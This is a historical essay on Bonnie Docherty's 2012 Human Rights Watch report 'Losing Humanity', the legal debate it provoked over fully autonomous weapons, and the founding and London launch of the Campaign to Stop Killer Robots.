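# Bonnie Docherty and the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

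## From cluster munitions to killer robots: how the coalition was formed, 2001 to October 2012

Bonnie Docherty is a lawyer and arms researcher at Human Rights Watch, an international organisation that investigates and campaigns against abuses. She also teaches at Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. She wrote *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*, which the two institutions published in November 2012. It was the first detailed report by a non-governmental organisation (NGO) on fully autonomous weapons, and it called for a ban on them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs seeking a treaty that includes such a ban, had formed the month before.

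Docherty's colleague Mary Wareham, advocacy director of Human Rights Watch's Arms Division, organised the coalition. She sounded out other groups and then coordinated the campaign until March 2021. As far as the record shows, Docherty did not organise the coalition herself. In a 2018 Future of Life Institute podcast, she described her part as "most of the research and writing" on the issue for Human Rights Watch and Harvard. Steve Goose ran the division where they both worked. Jody Williams, who won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, pressed NGOs to take up the issue.

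Human Rights Watch (2012) defined a fully autonomous weapon in the report as one that could "select and engage targets without human intervention", meaning that it would both choose the target and fire at it. "Killer robot" is the popular name for such a weapon. An armed drone falls outside the definition because a remote operator still makes the decision to kill. Wareham said in the podcast that the campaign was about weapons that physically kill people, and so not about cyberattacks as such. In 2020 she told the writers' group Collective 20 that it was not targeting existing defences such as Israel's Iron Dome or the US Navy's Phalanx gun. In 2012 nobody had yet built a fully autonomous weapon, and some experts thought one was 20 to 30 years away.

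### Docherty's route through cluster munitions

Docherty spent three years as a reporter for a newspaper in the Boston suburbs, and in 1998 talked her way into a trip to Bosnia with US peacekeepers. After law school she joined Human Rights Watch, where her first day in the office was to be 12 September 2001. After the attacks the day before, the Arms Division dropped whatever assignment it had planned for her. Six months later she was in Afghanistan, investigating why US cluster munitions had killed so many civilians.

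A cluster munition is a bomb or rocket that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of smaller explosives, called submunitions, over an area about the size of a sports field. Many fail to go off on landing and explode months or years later, when a farmer or a child disturbs them. Docherty has said that in the village of Ishaq Suleiman, near Herat, a boy of four or five handed her a piece of a cluster munition that he was using as a toy. Over the next seven years she investigated attacks in Iraq, Lebanon, Israel and Georgia. She told the Harvard Gazette, in the interview *Fighting for disarmament*, that she and two Harvard students reached the Lebanese town of Halta in 2006 two hours after a submunition had killed a 12-year-old boy. He had picked it up to throw at his brother, who was pelting him with pinecones.

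Evidence of this kind informed the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which took effect on 1 August 2010. Human Rights Watch had co-founded the Cluster Munition Coalition, and Docherty took part in the 15 months of negotiations that led to the convention. Her students helped write the papers that campaigners handed to diplomats.

Docherty calls this work humanitarian disarmament. Its goal is to end civilian suffering rather than to protect national security, and she traces it to the Mine Ban Treaty of the 1990s. Traditional arms control mostly deals with how many weapons states may hold and how they can check on one another. Advocates of humanitarian disarmament look at the harm a weapon does to people and, if it is severe enough, call for a ban. "We don't do arms control," Wareham told the political scientists Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen. Their 2019 study, *Targeting Lethal Weapons*,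 is the closest academic account of how the coalition came together.

Docherty and her colleagues carried over a method that began with research and moved to a report, a coalition and then a treaty. Goose described the later steps in a speech at the campaign's first conference (Wareham 2013, *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*). He said the campaign would need a wide alliance of NGOs, a core group of sympathetic governments, and the involvement of the International Committee of the Red Cross and UN agencies. The earlier work on cluster munitions had been less orderly. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, Human Rights Watch at first opposed a ban on those weapons and asked for a moratorium on making and selling them. It sought a ban on fully autonomous weapons from the start.

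The new campaign also lacked the evidence of actual harm that had made the earlier ones persuasive, and it had no equivalent of Halta to visit. Laura Boillot, who had worked on cluster munitions before joining the British group Article 36, told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that campaigners on landmines and cluster bombs had relied heavily on the victims' perspective, and that "we can't do that with killer robots". Docherty's case had to rest on legal analysis and on predictions about what machines would be able to do, which are much easier to dispute than physical evidence. She has since defended acting on such predictions by citing the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty should not delay action where there is a significant risk of public harm. Goose saw an advantage in the timing, because no government yet had an explicit policy of acquiring these weapons and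 so none had a position to defend.

Campaigners had one encouraging precedent in the 1995 agreement by states to ban blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them on a battlefield. The ban was a protocol to the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN-backed treaty whose members meet in Geneva and which restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. The CCW works by consensus, so a single objecting state can block a decision. Campaigners knew its limits. The cluster munitions ban had been negotiated outside it, and Docherty regards its 1980 rules on incendiary weapons as weak. But the laser protocol showed that a preemptive ban, one agreed before a weapon is in service, was legally possible.

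### Who was there first

Human Rights Watch came late to the subject. In a kit for activists, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) credits roboticists and artificial intelligence experts with raising the alarm. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, had been taking the issue to the press since 2007. In 2009 he founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. All four were academics and wrote academic papers. Sharkey later said that it had mostly felt like "shouting down a wind tunnel".

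Philip Alston, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, also warned the General Assembly in a 2010 report that lethal robotic technology raised urgent legal and ethical questions, and he asked for an expert group to study them. Several future members of the coalition then published on the subject. Mines Action Canada's press release for the campaign's launch, *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013), lists an April 2011 article in which Williams called for a ban, a May 2011 report on drones and robots by the Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi, and a March 2012 call for a ban by Article 36.

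On the basis of that last call, Article 36's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London* (2013) describes the group as the first NGO to call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Whether it was first depends on whether an earlier proposal by ICRAC counts as such a call, but either way Human Rights Watch came later. The political scientist Charli Carpenter wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva, on the day *Losing Humanity* came out, that at a 2010 meeting in Berlin ICRAC had proposed a norm against deploying such weapons, but she credited Article 36 with first suggesting an outright ban.

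### Why Human Rights Watch took it up

Carpenter had been following the issue for years as an example of neglect. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, Carpenter (2011) compared two weapons that had attracted campaigns and prohibitions, landmines and blinding lasers, with two that had not, depleted uranium and autonomous weapons. She argued that they fared differently because a few highly connected organisations decide which causes the rest of the network takes seriously. On her account, however long people like Sharkey lobby, their success depends on whether Human Rights Watch or the Red Cross adopts the issue. According to her later book, *'Lost' Causes*, both had at first turned this one down as too close to science fiction.

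Events in 2012 fitted her theory rather well. She called Human Rights Watch's decision a watershed, partly because of the organisation's standing and partly because a full report takes more thought and money than a press release. Her theory explains the decision's importance better than its timing. To explain the timing, in her book she points to a September 2011 speech on autonomous weapons and the laws of war by Jakob Kellenberger, president of the Red Cross committee. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen reread the speech and found that he had expressed little alarm. Kellenberger had said that compliance with the law would depend on the quality of sensors and programming, and had asked his audience to consider that such weapons might spare civilians.

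Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen think competition led Human Rights Watch to act. Wareham told them that the subject first appeared in an internal planning memo there in October 2011, and that the memo circulated for about a year "with no particular urgency". Article 36 called for a ban on 5 March 2012, by their dating, and Human Rights Watch began work on its report soon afterwards. They infer that it acted to keep control over how the issue would be framed. A ban on humanitarian grounds suited the skills of people who had worked on landmines, whereas regulation would have meant technical arguments about degrees of autonomy, which ICRAC's scientists knew more about.

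The chronology is too loose to support so strong a conclusion. The memo predates Article 36's announcement by five months, so the announcement cannot have given Human Rights Watch the idea, though it may well have led the organisation to act sooner. Wareham dates her conversations with outside groups to both 2011 and 2012, and says she was talking to many of the people Docherty was consulting for the report. If her memory is right, the research may have begun before March 2012. Article 36 later became a founding member and organised the London launch, which looks at least as much like partnership as rivalry.

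A more ordinary explanation, that campaigners had been busy with earlier work, has better support. Wareham told Collective 20 that these weapons had concerned the Arms Division for years, but that it lacked the time and resources until 2011, when its staff were watching developments "with growing horror". The cluster munitions treaty had taken effect the previous summer. This fits another argument by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, that new disarmament campaigns tend to start when people become free from an old one.

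### Two tracks, 2011 and 2012

From then on, Docherty interviewed experts and drafted the report. Wareham recalled in the Future of Life Institute podcast that she asked many of the same people whether they shared Human Rights Watch's concerns, whether an international coalition was needed to speak to governments with one voice, and "what should we do once we launch this report?" Wareham moved from New Zealand to the United States in 2012 because she was tired of travelling halfway around the world for the job.

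Wareham knew whom to ask because she had helped Williams coordinate the landmine campaign in the 1990s. She and her colleagues started with groups they had worked with on cluster munitions and approached Sharkey later. Human Rights Watch staff usually begin from the law, but according to Human Rights Watch (2020), the list of ethical, moral and operational worries grew as they talked to others.

Williams had come to the subject separately. While writing an article about drones, she found the research on weapons that would attack on their own, and she told the 2013 conference that it had left her "completely horrified" and determined to start talking to NGOs about a campaign. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, who interviewed Wareham, Goose edited *Losing Humanity* and Williams, who is married to him, commented on it at length. Williams may have brought the term "killer robots" to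 the campaign, but she did not coin it, although Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen say she did. Sparrow had published a paper called "Killer Robots" in 2007, and Carpenter's 2011 article cites it.

### New York, 19 October 2012

Human Rights Watch called the founding meeting. Wareham, in *Passing the Baton*, writes that it invited a dozen activists from a handful of organisations to discuss what to do about military investment in artificial intelligence and other new technologies. Mines Action Canada gives the date as 19 October 2012 and the number of organisations as seven. Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning* names them:

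- Human Rights Watch
- Article 36
- ICRAC
- IKV Pax Christi
- Mines Action Canada, a coalition of Canadian NGOs formed to work on landmines
- the Nobel Women's Initiative, which Williams had set up with five other laureates
- the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which works to eliminate weapons of mass destruction

The seven NGOs agreed to establish the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to seek a preemptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, based on the principle that humans should control the use of force. They formed its steering committee and planned to invite other NGOs to endorse the campaign. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom and the Association for Aid and Relief, a Japanese aid organisation, soon joined the committee. The campaign launched publicly in April 2013.

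Other accounts differ on the date. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen date the meeting to 17 November and list seven groups, three of which are not on the campaign's own list. In *The Politics of Advocacy*, published in World Politics Review, Carpenter writes that the steering committee formed within a month after the report. Human Rights Watch has given 2013 as the founding year, presumably meaning the launch. October 2012 is by far the safest date, since the 2013 press release and the campaign's first-year review both give it, and a campaign statement at the UN in October 2015 marked three years since the New York meeting (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots 2015).

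No known source shows whether Docherty attended the meeting. The accounts of it list organisations rather than people, and Wareham does not mention her when recalling it. She may have been there, since the meeting was about the subject of her report, which was a month from publication. The seven organisations committed themselves before *Losing Humanity* was published, which counts against any claim that the report founded the campaign. But Wareham had been asking people for months what they should do once it appeared, so the coalition was partly a response to a report that Docherty was still writing.

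## What "Losing Humanity" argued, November 2012

Human Rights Watch (2012) published the 50-page report on 19 November 2012, a month after the New York meeting. In the acknowledgments, Human Rights Watch credits Docherty with researching and writing it. Julia Fitzpatrick and Trevor Keck, students at the International Human Rights Clinic, contributed to it. Goose edited the report, Williams commented on it, and Sharkey did a technical review. He was hardly neutral, since he had long argued that robots could not tell soldiers from civilians.

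Docherty argued that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with international humanitarian law, and that they would remove the human restraints that protect civilians when the law fails. She also argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for their unlawful killings. Some of these claims depend on what machines could do in 2012, but her critics had more trouble with the others, which would apply to any machine, however capable.

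The critics were mostly American specialists in national security law. Kenneth Anderson of American University and Matthew Waxman of Columbia had drafted an essay, *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012), by April 2012. It dealt mainly with how the Pentagon should make policy on such weapons. After the report came out, they wrote a longer version and changed its focus because Human Rights Watch was now campaigning for a ban, according to Opinio Juris' *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013).

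Michael Schmitt, who chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, wrote the fullest legal reply. He and Docherty had argued before, in 2003, when she and two colleagues published a response to his assessment of the invasion of Iraq.

### Which weapons she meant

Docherty sorted robotic weapons by how much a person has to do with each attack:

- human in the loop: the robot selects targets and fires only on a person's command
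- human on the loop: the robot selects targets and fires by itself, while an operator watches and can override it
- human out of the loop: the robot selects targets and fires without any human input

Her term "fully autonomous weapon" covers every out-of-the-loop weapon and some on-the-loop ones. She argued that an operator's veto means little if the operator has no time to use it or must watch dozens of aircraft at once. She discussed C-RAM, a US system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. In a passage that Wittes (2012) quotes in *Tom Malinowski Responds on Lethal Autonomous Systems*, she cited the writer P. W. Singer's observation that C-RAM's operator has half a second to override the machine, and that few people will challenge what they take to be its better judgement.

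This is sensible, but it has the awkward consequence that whether a weapon counts as fully autonomous depends partly on the operator's workload. The same aircraft could meet the definition in a swarm but not when flying alone.

Docherty took her forecast of 20 to 30 years from military and robotics experts. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, called the proposed ban premature because nobody had yet fielded such a weapon.

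### Distinction and the frightened mother

The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and to aim only at combatants and military objects. Docherty expected robots to do this worst in the kind of war the United States and Israel had recently been fighting. Insurgents often wear no uniform and mix with civilians, so soldiers have to identify them by their conduct. A robot might lack the sensors to see what someone was doing. She argued that even with adequate sensors, it would lack the human qualities needed to judge the person's intentions.

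In Docherty's example, two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. A human soldier could recognise her fear and see that the children were only playing, and would hold fire. A robot might register only two armed figures and someone running towards it, and attack. Docherty added that picking up such cues requires an ability to relate to people, which no technical fix could give a machine.

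In 2012 it was reasonable to doubt that software could interpret such a scene. That part of the argument is less convincing now that many programs can describe one from a photograph, though acting reliably in a street where some people are trying to fool the machine is much harder. The claim about empathy would apply to any machine if it were true, but Docherty did little to show that it is. A machine without feelings could perhaps infer from the children's size, the mother's voice and the way all three move that nobody means harm. The example also assumes a calm soldier, and a tired and frightened one might fire too.

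Docherty considered a technical answer, the "ethical governor" proposed by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. This program would check each attack before the weapon fired. It would first test whether the attack broke a legal constraint, such as the ban on targeting civilians, and whether the robot's orders required the attack. If the attack passed, the program would estimate the military gain and civilian damage, and allow the weapon to fire only if the damage was acceptable. Arkin thought robots might eventually obey the law better than soldiers, since they would feel no fear or anger and would not need to shoot first to save themselves.

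Docherty replied that even strong proponents of these weapons counted telling soldiers from civilians among several "daunting problems". Her own example shows that the governor would not solve this problem, because it can check only the description of the scene that the robot's sensors and software supply. If they have mislabelled the mother as an attacker, the attack passes the governor's check.

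Schmitt criticised the legal reasoning, accusing Docherty of confusing whether a weapon is unlawful in itself with whether someone has used a lawful weapon unlawfully. Biological weapons are unlawful in themselves, even against enemy troops. The Scud missiles that Iraq launched in the 1991 Gulf War were far too inaccurate to fire at cities, but they were not unlawful in themselves, because Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. By the same reasoning, armed forces could lawfully use a robot wholly unable to recognise civilians against tanks in a remote desert, or launch it from a warship far from shipping lanes, provided they could confine it to the area.

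Schmitt is right about this, and it disproves the general claim that such weapons could never comply with the law. But he also accepted that an autonomous anti-personnel weapon designed for cities would be unlawful in itself unless it could tell civilians from combatants, which is the case that worried Docherty most. Their main disagreement is over whether the danger of that weapon justifies also giving up the one used in the desert.

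Benjamin Wittes, editor of the blog Lawfare, objected to a total ban. Wittes (2012), in *Does Human Rights Watch Prefer Disproportionate and Indiscriminate Humans to Discriminating and Proportionate Robots?*, granted the example of the mother for the sake of argument and turned to easier cases, such as an underwater weapon that hunts enemy submarines. He argued that if machines protected civilians better than people did in even a few settings, a total ban would lead to avoidable civilian deaths. As an example of human error, Schmitt cites the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 because they believed it was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing.

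Tom Malinowski, Human Rights Watch's Washington director, answered that remotely controlled robots offer the same benefits, since the machine can find the submarine and a person can approve the torpedo. Wittes replied with a case in which the person would get in the way. He imagined a small hovering robot that watches a terrorist leader who keeps his family close, and fires in the split second when the blast would miss the family.

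That is a good counterexample, and Malinowski did not really dispute it. In a January 2013 post that Wittes (2013) published as *Tom Malinowski Ups the Game in Lawfare's Discussion of Killer Robots*, he accepted that robots might use force lawfully in some cases, even against people. He worried about situations that programmers would not foresee, such as children wearing jackets they had scavenged from dead soldiers. He was now arguing that these weapons would do more harm than good, which is a weaker claim than Docherty's that they "would not be able to abide by" the law, and easier to defend.

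### Proportionality, necessity and public conscience

An attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Docherty pointed out that this judgement depends so heavily on context that slightly different facts can change it. Programmers could not prepare a robot for every situation, so it would have to interpret events as they happened. Courts ask what a reasonable commander would have done, and she did not believe software could duplicate the psychological processes behind such a decision.

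Schmitt divided the calculation into civilian harm and military advantage. Armed forces already estimate civilian harm by a largely scientific procedure, based on the weapon's precision, its blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside. A machine could do that about as well. Military advantage is harder to assess, and he admitted that machines were unlikely to do it robustly in the near future. He proposed that people decide in advance how much civilian harm would be acceptable for a given target, such as a tank. The robot could then raise the limit if it found a concentration of tanks, or adjust it according to whether a tank was heading towards the front.

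In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), Anderson and Waxman suggested a cruder rule for early versions. If the weapon detected any human within a set distance of the target, it would have to hold fire or check with an operator. They thought engineers were still far from building a machine that could assess proportionality among large numbers of civilians.

In both proposals, a person makes most of the judgement beforehand, so neither shows a machine making the judgement that Docherty thought impossible. That may satisfy the law, but the person's estimate can go out of date. Schmitt himself observed that destroying a command post is worth more early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat, and he wanted the limits to be very conservative and easy for operators to change.

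Docherty's argument from military necessity is less successful. She treated necessity as a separate rule, under which armed forces may use only the force they need to defeat the enemy. Her example was a robot sentry that has shot an intruder once, cannot tell whether he is faking, slightly hurt or incapacitated, and so shoots him again. Schmitt answered that necessity underlies the whole body of law and adds no separate test. He seems right about that, but the sentry remains a problem because another rule forbids attacks on people incapacitated by wounds.

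The Martens Clause, from the Hague Convention of 1899, provides that where no treaty covers a case, the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" still protect people. Docherty wrote only that fully autonomous weapons "might contravene" it. She acknowledged that there was no consensus, but said that many people were shocked by the idea of machines killing without supervision, and that states should take their view into account. This objection would apply even to a robot that never made a mistake. Schmitt replied that the clause only fills gaps between treaties, and that modern treaties leave so few gaps that the clause was very unlikely to make a weapon unlawful by itself.

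Schmitt also noted that Docherty did not examine the duty to take precautions in attack, which includes choosing the means likely to cause least harm to civilians without losing military advantage. Under that rule, a commander already may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one could feasibly do the same job with less civilian harm. Schmitt added that where the autonomous weapon would be safer for civilians, a ban would leave the commander free to use the more dangerous one.

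### Compassion and the cost of going to war

Docherty thought that compassion, as well as law, protects civilians. Soldiers can identify with the people in front of them and decline to kill. She conceded that robots would lack rage and fear as well as compassion, but argued that killing becomes easier without compassion, and that a dictator could use robots against his own people without worrying that his troops would turn on him.

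Schmitt answered that emotions had also driven atrocities in Rwanda, the Balkans and Darfur. Neither side offered a way to measure whether human emotion prevents more civilian deaths than it causes, so this part of the argument is unresolved.

The point about dictators is stronger, because better technology would make the problem worse. Malinowski developed it in a reply that Anderson and Waxman (2012) posted as *Tom Malinowski Responds on Autonomous Lethal Systems*. He wrote that even the worst rulers have to consider that their troops may rebel or fail to act, whereas autonomous weapons would give them an army that never refused an order. Anderson and Waxman doubted that a treaty would restrain such a ruler, or that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, needed sophisticated robots to kill civilians. That is a fair objection to a treaty, but it does not reduce the danger Malinowski described.

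Docherty also warned that leaders who did not have to risk their own soldiers might go to war more readily, and that civilians in the battle zone would suffer more as a result. Anderson and Waxman (2012), in *Human Rights Watch Report on Killer Robots, and Our Critique*, objected that this amounts to holding soldiers and civilians hostage to restrain politicians, and that the argument would apply equally to existing weapons that strike from a distance. The second objection is hard to answer because remotely piloted drones also keep soldiers out of danger, and Malinowski recommended remote control in place of full autonomy.

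Much of this rests on the belief that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however well it performs. Anderson and Waxman recognised that evidence could not settle the matter, since people either accept the principle or do not. They expected opinion to shift as people grew used to trusting driverless cars and surgical robots with their lives. Malinowski asked how people would feel if they learned that a computer had judged the death of someone they loved proportionate to the value of a target.

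### Who would answer for an unlawful killing

When a soldier murders civilians, a court can punish the soldier, and the threat of punishment may deter others. Docherty asked who would take the soldier's place if a robot did the killing, and rejected each candidate:

- The commander could not fairly take the blame for an attack that he or she had no means of foreseeing or preventing. Docherty allowed an exception for reckless deployment, for example by a commander who knew that the weapon was likely to kill civilians where he sent it.
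- The programmer could not predict every choice of a machine built to make its own.
- The manufacturer would normally escape liability if it had told the military about the risks, and victims of war are often too poor and too far away to sue in a foreign court.
- The robot cannot suffer, so punishing it would deter nothing and give victims' families no sense of justice.

She concluded that there was "no fair and effective way to assign legal responsibility", a problem that campaigners came to call the accountability gap. Most of the reasoning comes from Sparrow, the philosopher who helped found ICRAC. His 2007 paper "Killer Robots" had already rejected holding the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine responsible. The underlying idea came from another philosopher, Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that machines which learn create a "responsibility gap" because their makers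 can no longer predict or control what they will do. Docherty applied these ideas to how the law works in practice, including victims' chances of bringing a case.

Schmitt said she had started from a false premise, because people remain responsible even when nobody controls a particular attack. Anyone who programs a robot to commit war crimes is guilty of them. An operator who sends a robot into an area full of civilians is also guilty if the robot cannot recognise them. Commanders are guilty if they order such an attack, or know of it and fail to stop it or to punish those responsible.

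Docherty's exception already covers most of this, since in each of Schmitt's cases somebody has acted deliberately or recklessly. Schmitt hardly discusses the difficult case, in which a weapon passes its tests, is deployed under sensible orders and then kills civilians in a way nobody expected. He compares a malfunctioning robot to a missile that loses guidance, for which the law might well hold nobody criminally responsible. That comparison is fair only if the robot's choice is more like a mechanical failure than a soldier's decision.

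Anderson and Waxman argued instead that criminal trials are only one of many ways to enforce the laws of war. Better engineering could make such deaths rarer, but the gap would exist for any machine whose makers could not fully predict its behaviour.

### What the report asked for

Docherty made three recommendations to all states:

- ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons in a legally binding international instrument
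- adopt national laws and policies that impose the same ban
- begin reviewing technologies and components that could lead to such weapons, starting at the very beginning of development and continuing through testing

"Losing Humanity" recommended that roboticists and others who develop robotic weapons establish a professional code of conduct for research on autonomous weapons, especially those that could become fully autonomous, so that developers consider the legal and ethical concerns at every stage.

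The call for reviews builds on Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Schmitt agreed that early reviews were wise. Malinowski wanted an early ban because he thought it would be difficult or impossible to turn back once major powers had built these weapons into their arsenals and strategies. Wittes asked in reply why anyone needed a treaty if existing law already forbids using robots that cannot comply with it. In the January post that Wittes published, Malinowski answered that existing law does not deter dictators, and that binding rules could limit the production and export of such weapons.

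The scope of the proposed ban was less clear. Malinowski wrote that Human Rights Watch had not argued for banning automated systems that fire on incoming missiles. Wittes welcomed this but noted that the recommendation contained no such exemption, and that Docherty had described such defences, including Israel's Iron Dome, as "one step on the road to autonomy". The report partly supports both men. Docherty applied the ban to robots that could choose to use lethal force, which suggests human targets, but she also wrote that automatic defences needed further study.

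She left the boundary open on purpose, writing that it would take more study to decide "where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable autonomy". Anderson and Waxman doubted that anyone could draw it, because they expected autonomy to arrive in small steps. At first, a robot might point out enemy weapons to an operator, who decides whether to fire. A later model might fire unless the operator vetoes the attack, and the next might ask permission only when it expects civilian harm above a certain level. Civilian products would also use the same technology, which would make a ban on development especially hard to apply.

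Malinowski replied that armed forces know the difference between a person and a machine making a life-or-death decision, and that states had banned blinding lasers even though the underlying technology has acceptable civilian uses. But Docherty had already identified the case that makes this distinction difficult, in which an operator formally makes the final decision but has only half a second to do so.

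## From report to public campaign, November 2012 to November 2013

Goose wrote in *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons* that "Losing Humanity" received extensive media attention and started the first widespread public debate on such weapons. He had edited the report and so had an interest in its reception, but national security lawyers did respond within weeks. The campaign's records describe further coverage the following spring, when it launched in London and the Associated Press ran a story about a UN report on the subject.

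### The Pentagon's directive

On 21 November 2012, two days after the report came out, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its first public policy on autonomy in weapons. The report can hardly have prompted it, since no large department writes and approves such a policy in two days. The directive set different rules for different weapons:

- An autonomous weapon could use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, and only against equipment.
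- An autonomous weapon under human supervision could be used for local defence against sudden or overwhelming attacks, but could not select people as targets.
- Anything outside these limits needed the approval of three senior officials (two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs), once before development formally began and once more before the weapon entered service.

Every weapon also had to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people using it.

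In its press release for the London launch, Human Rights Watch (2013) said the directive required a human to be "in-the-loop" for now, and called it the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons. Duck of Minerva's *Parsing the DOD's Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2012) had already read the directive differently, saying the Pentagon did not require every autonomous weapon to have a human fail-safe.

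The blog's reading is better, because the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" could mean many things, and three officials could approve a lethal weapon with nobody in the loop. Stephen Townley, a US delegate, told the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013 that the directive was a "flexible" framework with a stringent review process for certain new weapons. By November, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was writing that the directive required a human in the loop only "according to some views".

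"Moratorium" is easier to defend, because the default rule did exclude lethal force. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), produced with the Harvard clinic, used the word more carefully and described the policy's loopholes. The deputy secretary of defense could waive many of the testing and training requirements in cases of "urgent military operational need". The policy would expire within ten years unless the department renewed it. It allowed exports and did not cover the CIA. Docherty was the main researcher on the subject for both institutions and probably had a large part in the review.

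In the review, Human Rights Watch and the clinic also said they did not expect the ban to cover automatic defences such as Phalanx, C-RAM and Iron Dome, which settled the question Malinowski and Wittes had argued over.

### London, 22 and 23 April 2013

The steering committee held a conference for NGOs on 22 April, at Amnesty International UK's Human Rights Action Centre, and launched the campaign publicly the next day. Wareham recorded about 65 campaigners from 30 organisations, most of them British. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' press statement for the launch, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), gives the figures as 60 and 33. Wareham's figures are safer to use because she listed the participants by name. She organised the conference with Laura Boillot of Article 36 and Kate Castenson of Human Rights Watch.

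Williams, Sharkey and Goose gave the opening speeches. Williams recalled that the landmine campaign had also held its first NGO conference in London, twenty years earlier. Goose said the moral argument would decide the matter, because people were repelled by the idea of a machine choosing whom to kill. He called this reaction the "ugh" factor.

In the morning, Docherty and Kenny Pyetranker, a student at the clinic, led the workshop on legal concerns, and she reported its conclusions to the full conference. In the afternoon, she and Thomas Nash of Article 36 led the workshop on international outreach, and Nash reported its conclusions.

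Participants in the legal workshop listed work that "Losing Humanity" had left undone. They wanted the campaign to use human rights law as well as the laws of war. Otherwise a government could avoid the ban by denying that it was fighting an armed conflict, and the ban might not cover police use at all. They also wanted more research on accountability under international criminal law and national law.

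Campaigners considered what to say if these weapons became good enough to protect civilians. Docherty reported that the answer was the precautionary principle, and asked whether anyone would want to wait and find out. This explains why states should act before they have the evidence, but it gives them no reason to keep the ban if evidence later shows that the weapons can protect civilians. Asaro's workshop on ethics had a better answer. He reported that the argument from human rights was stronger, because letting a machine decide whether someone loses the right to life would be wrong however well the machine performed.

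On 23 April the campaign held a press conference at the Frontline Club. At lunchtime a talking "friendly" robot handed out bumper stickers in Parliament Square, and Docherty posed for a photograph with it. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign launch in London*, Admiral Lord West told an afternoon briefing in Parliament that he found the idea of artificial intelligence "doing targeting and weapon delivery quite abhorrent". The Ministry of Defence replied to the press that it had no plans to replace skilled military personnel with fully autonomous systems.

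The campaign gave journalists Williams, Sharkey, Goose, Nash and Wareham as its principal spokespersons. It listed Docherty as one of four "technical experts", with Altmann, Asaro and Richard Moyes of Article 36. But the interview footage it offered featured only Docherty, Williams, Sharkey and Goose. Human Rights Watch quoted only Goose in its press release. The next month, Goose and Asaro spoke for the campaign when it briefed journalists and diplomats in Geneva.

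As coordinator, Wareham ran the coalition and kept its records, while Docherty supplied legal research for others to use in public. News reports sometimes did not distinguish the coalition from Docherty's employer, Human Rights Watch. AFP's *Rights group launches campaign to ban 'killer robots'* (2013) attributed the launch to Human Rights Watch, which was one of nine organisations on the steering committee.

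### What the campaign took from the report

The launch statement followed the report closely on some points and left out others:

| | "Losing Humanity", November 2012 | Launch statement, April 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, or with too little supervision to matter | Weapons that select and attack targets without any human intervention |
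| Demand | Prohibit "development, production, and use" | A "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on the same three activities |
| Means | A binding international instrument; national laws and policies | An international treaty; national laws and other measures |
| Laws of war | Distinction, proportionality, military necessity, Martens Clause | Distinction and proportionality |
| Responsibility | No fair and effective way to hold anyone responsible | An "accountability gap" |
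| Resort to war | More likely if leaders need not risk their own troops | The same |
| Compassion and dictators | Robots lack compassion and would obey a dictator | Omitted |
| Arms race | Not in the report's summary | One of four listed concerns |
| Weapons reviews | Recommended to all states | Omitted |
| Code of conduct for roboticists | Recommended | Omitted |

The campaign's demand is its clearest borrowing. The three words alone would be weak evidence, because weapons treaties often list prohibited activities this way, but the campaign also proposed the same combination of a treaty and national laws. The definition has more than one possible source. Article 36 had called in March 2012 for a ban on systems that could "select and attack targets autonomously", and the Pentagon's definition was also similar.

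According to the campaign, its founding organisations agreed in October 2012 to establish the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". If they chose the name then, they cannot have taken it from Docherty's report, which was published a month later, though some of them knew she was writing it. Most people in the London communications workshop were comfortable with the name, which they thought confrontational but credible. They also preferred "stop" to "ban".

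The launch statement omitted Docherty's category of weapons with inadequate supervision, but the problem came up again at the conference. Moyes reported from the technical workshop that a person who presses a fire button when a red light goes on adds little. Article 36's standard of meaningful human control addresses the same problem.

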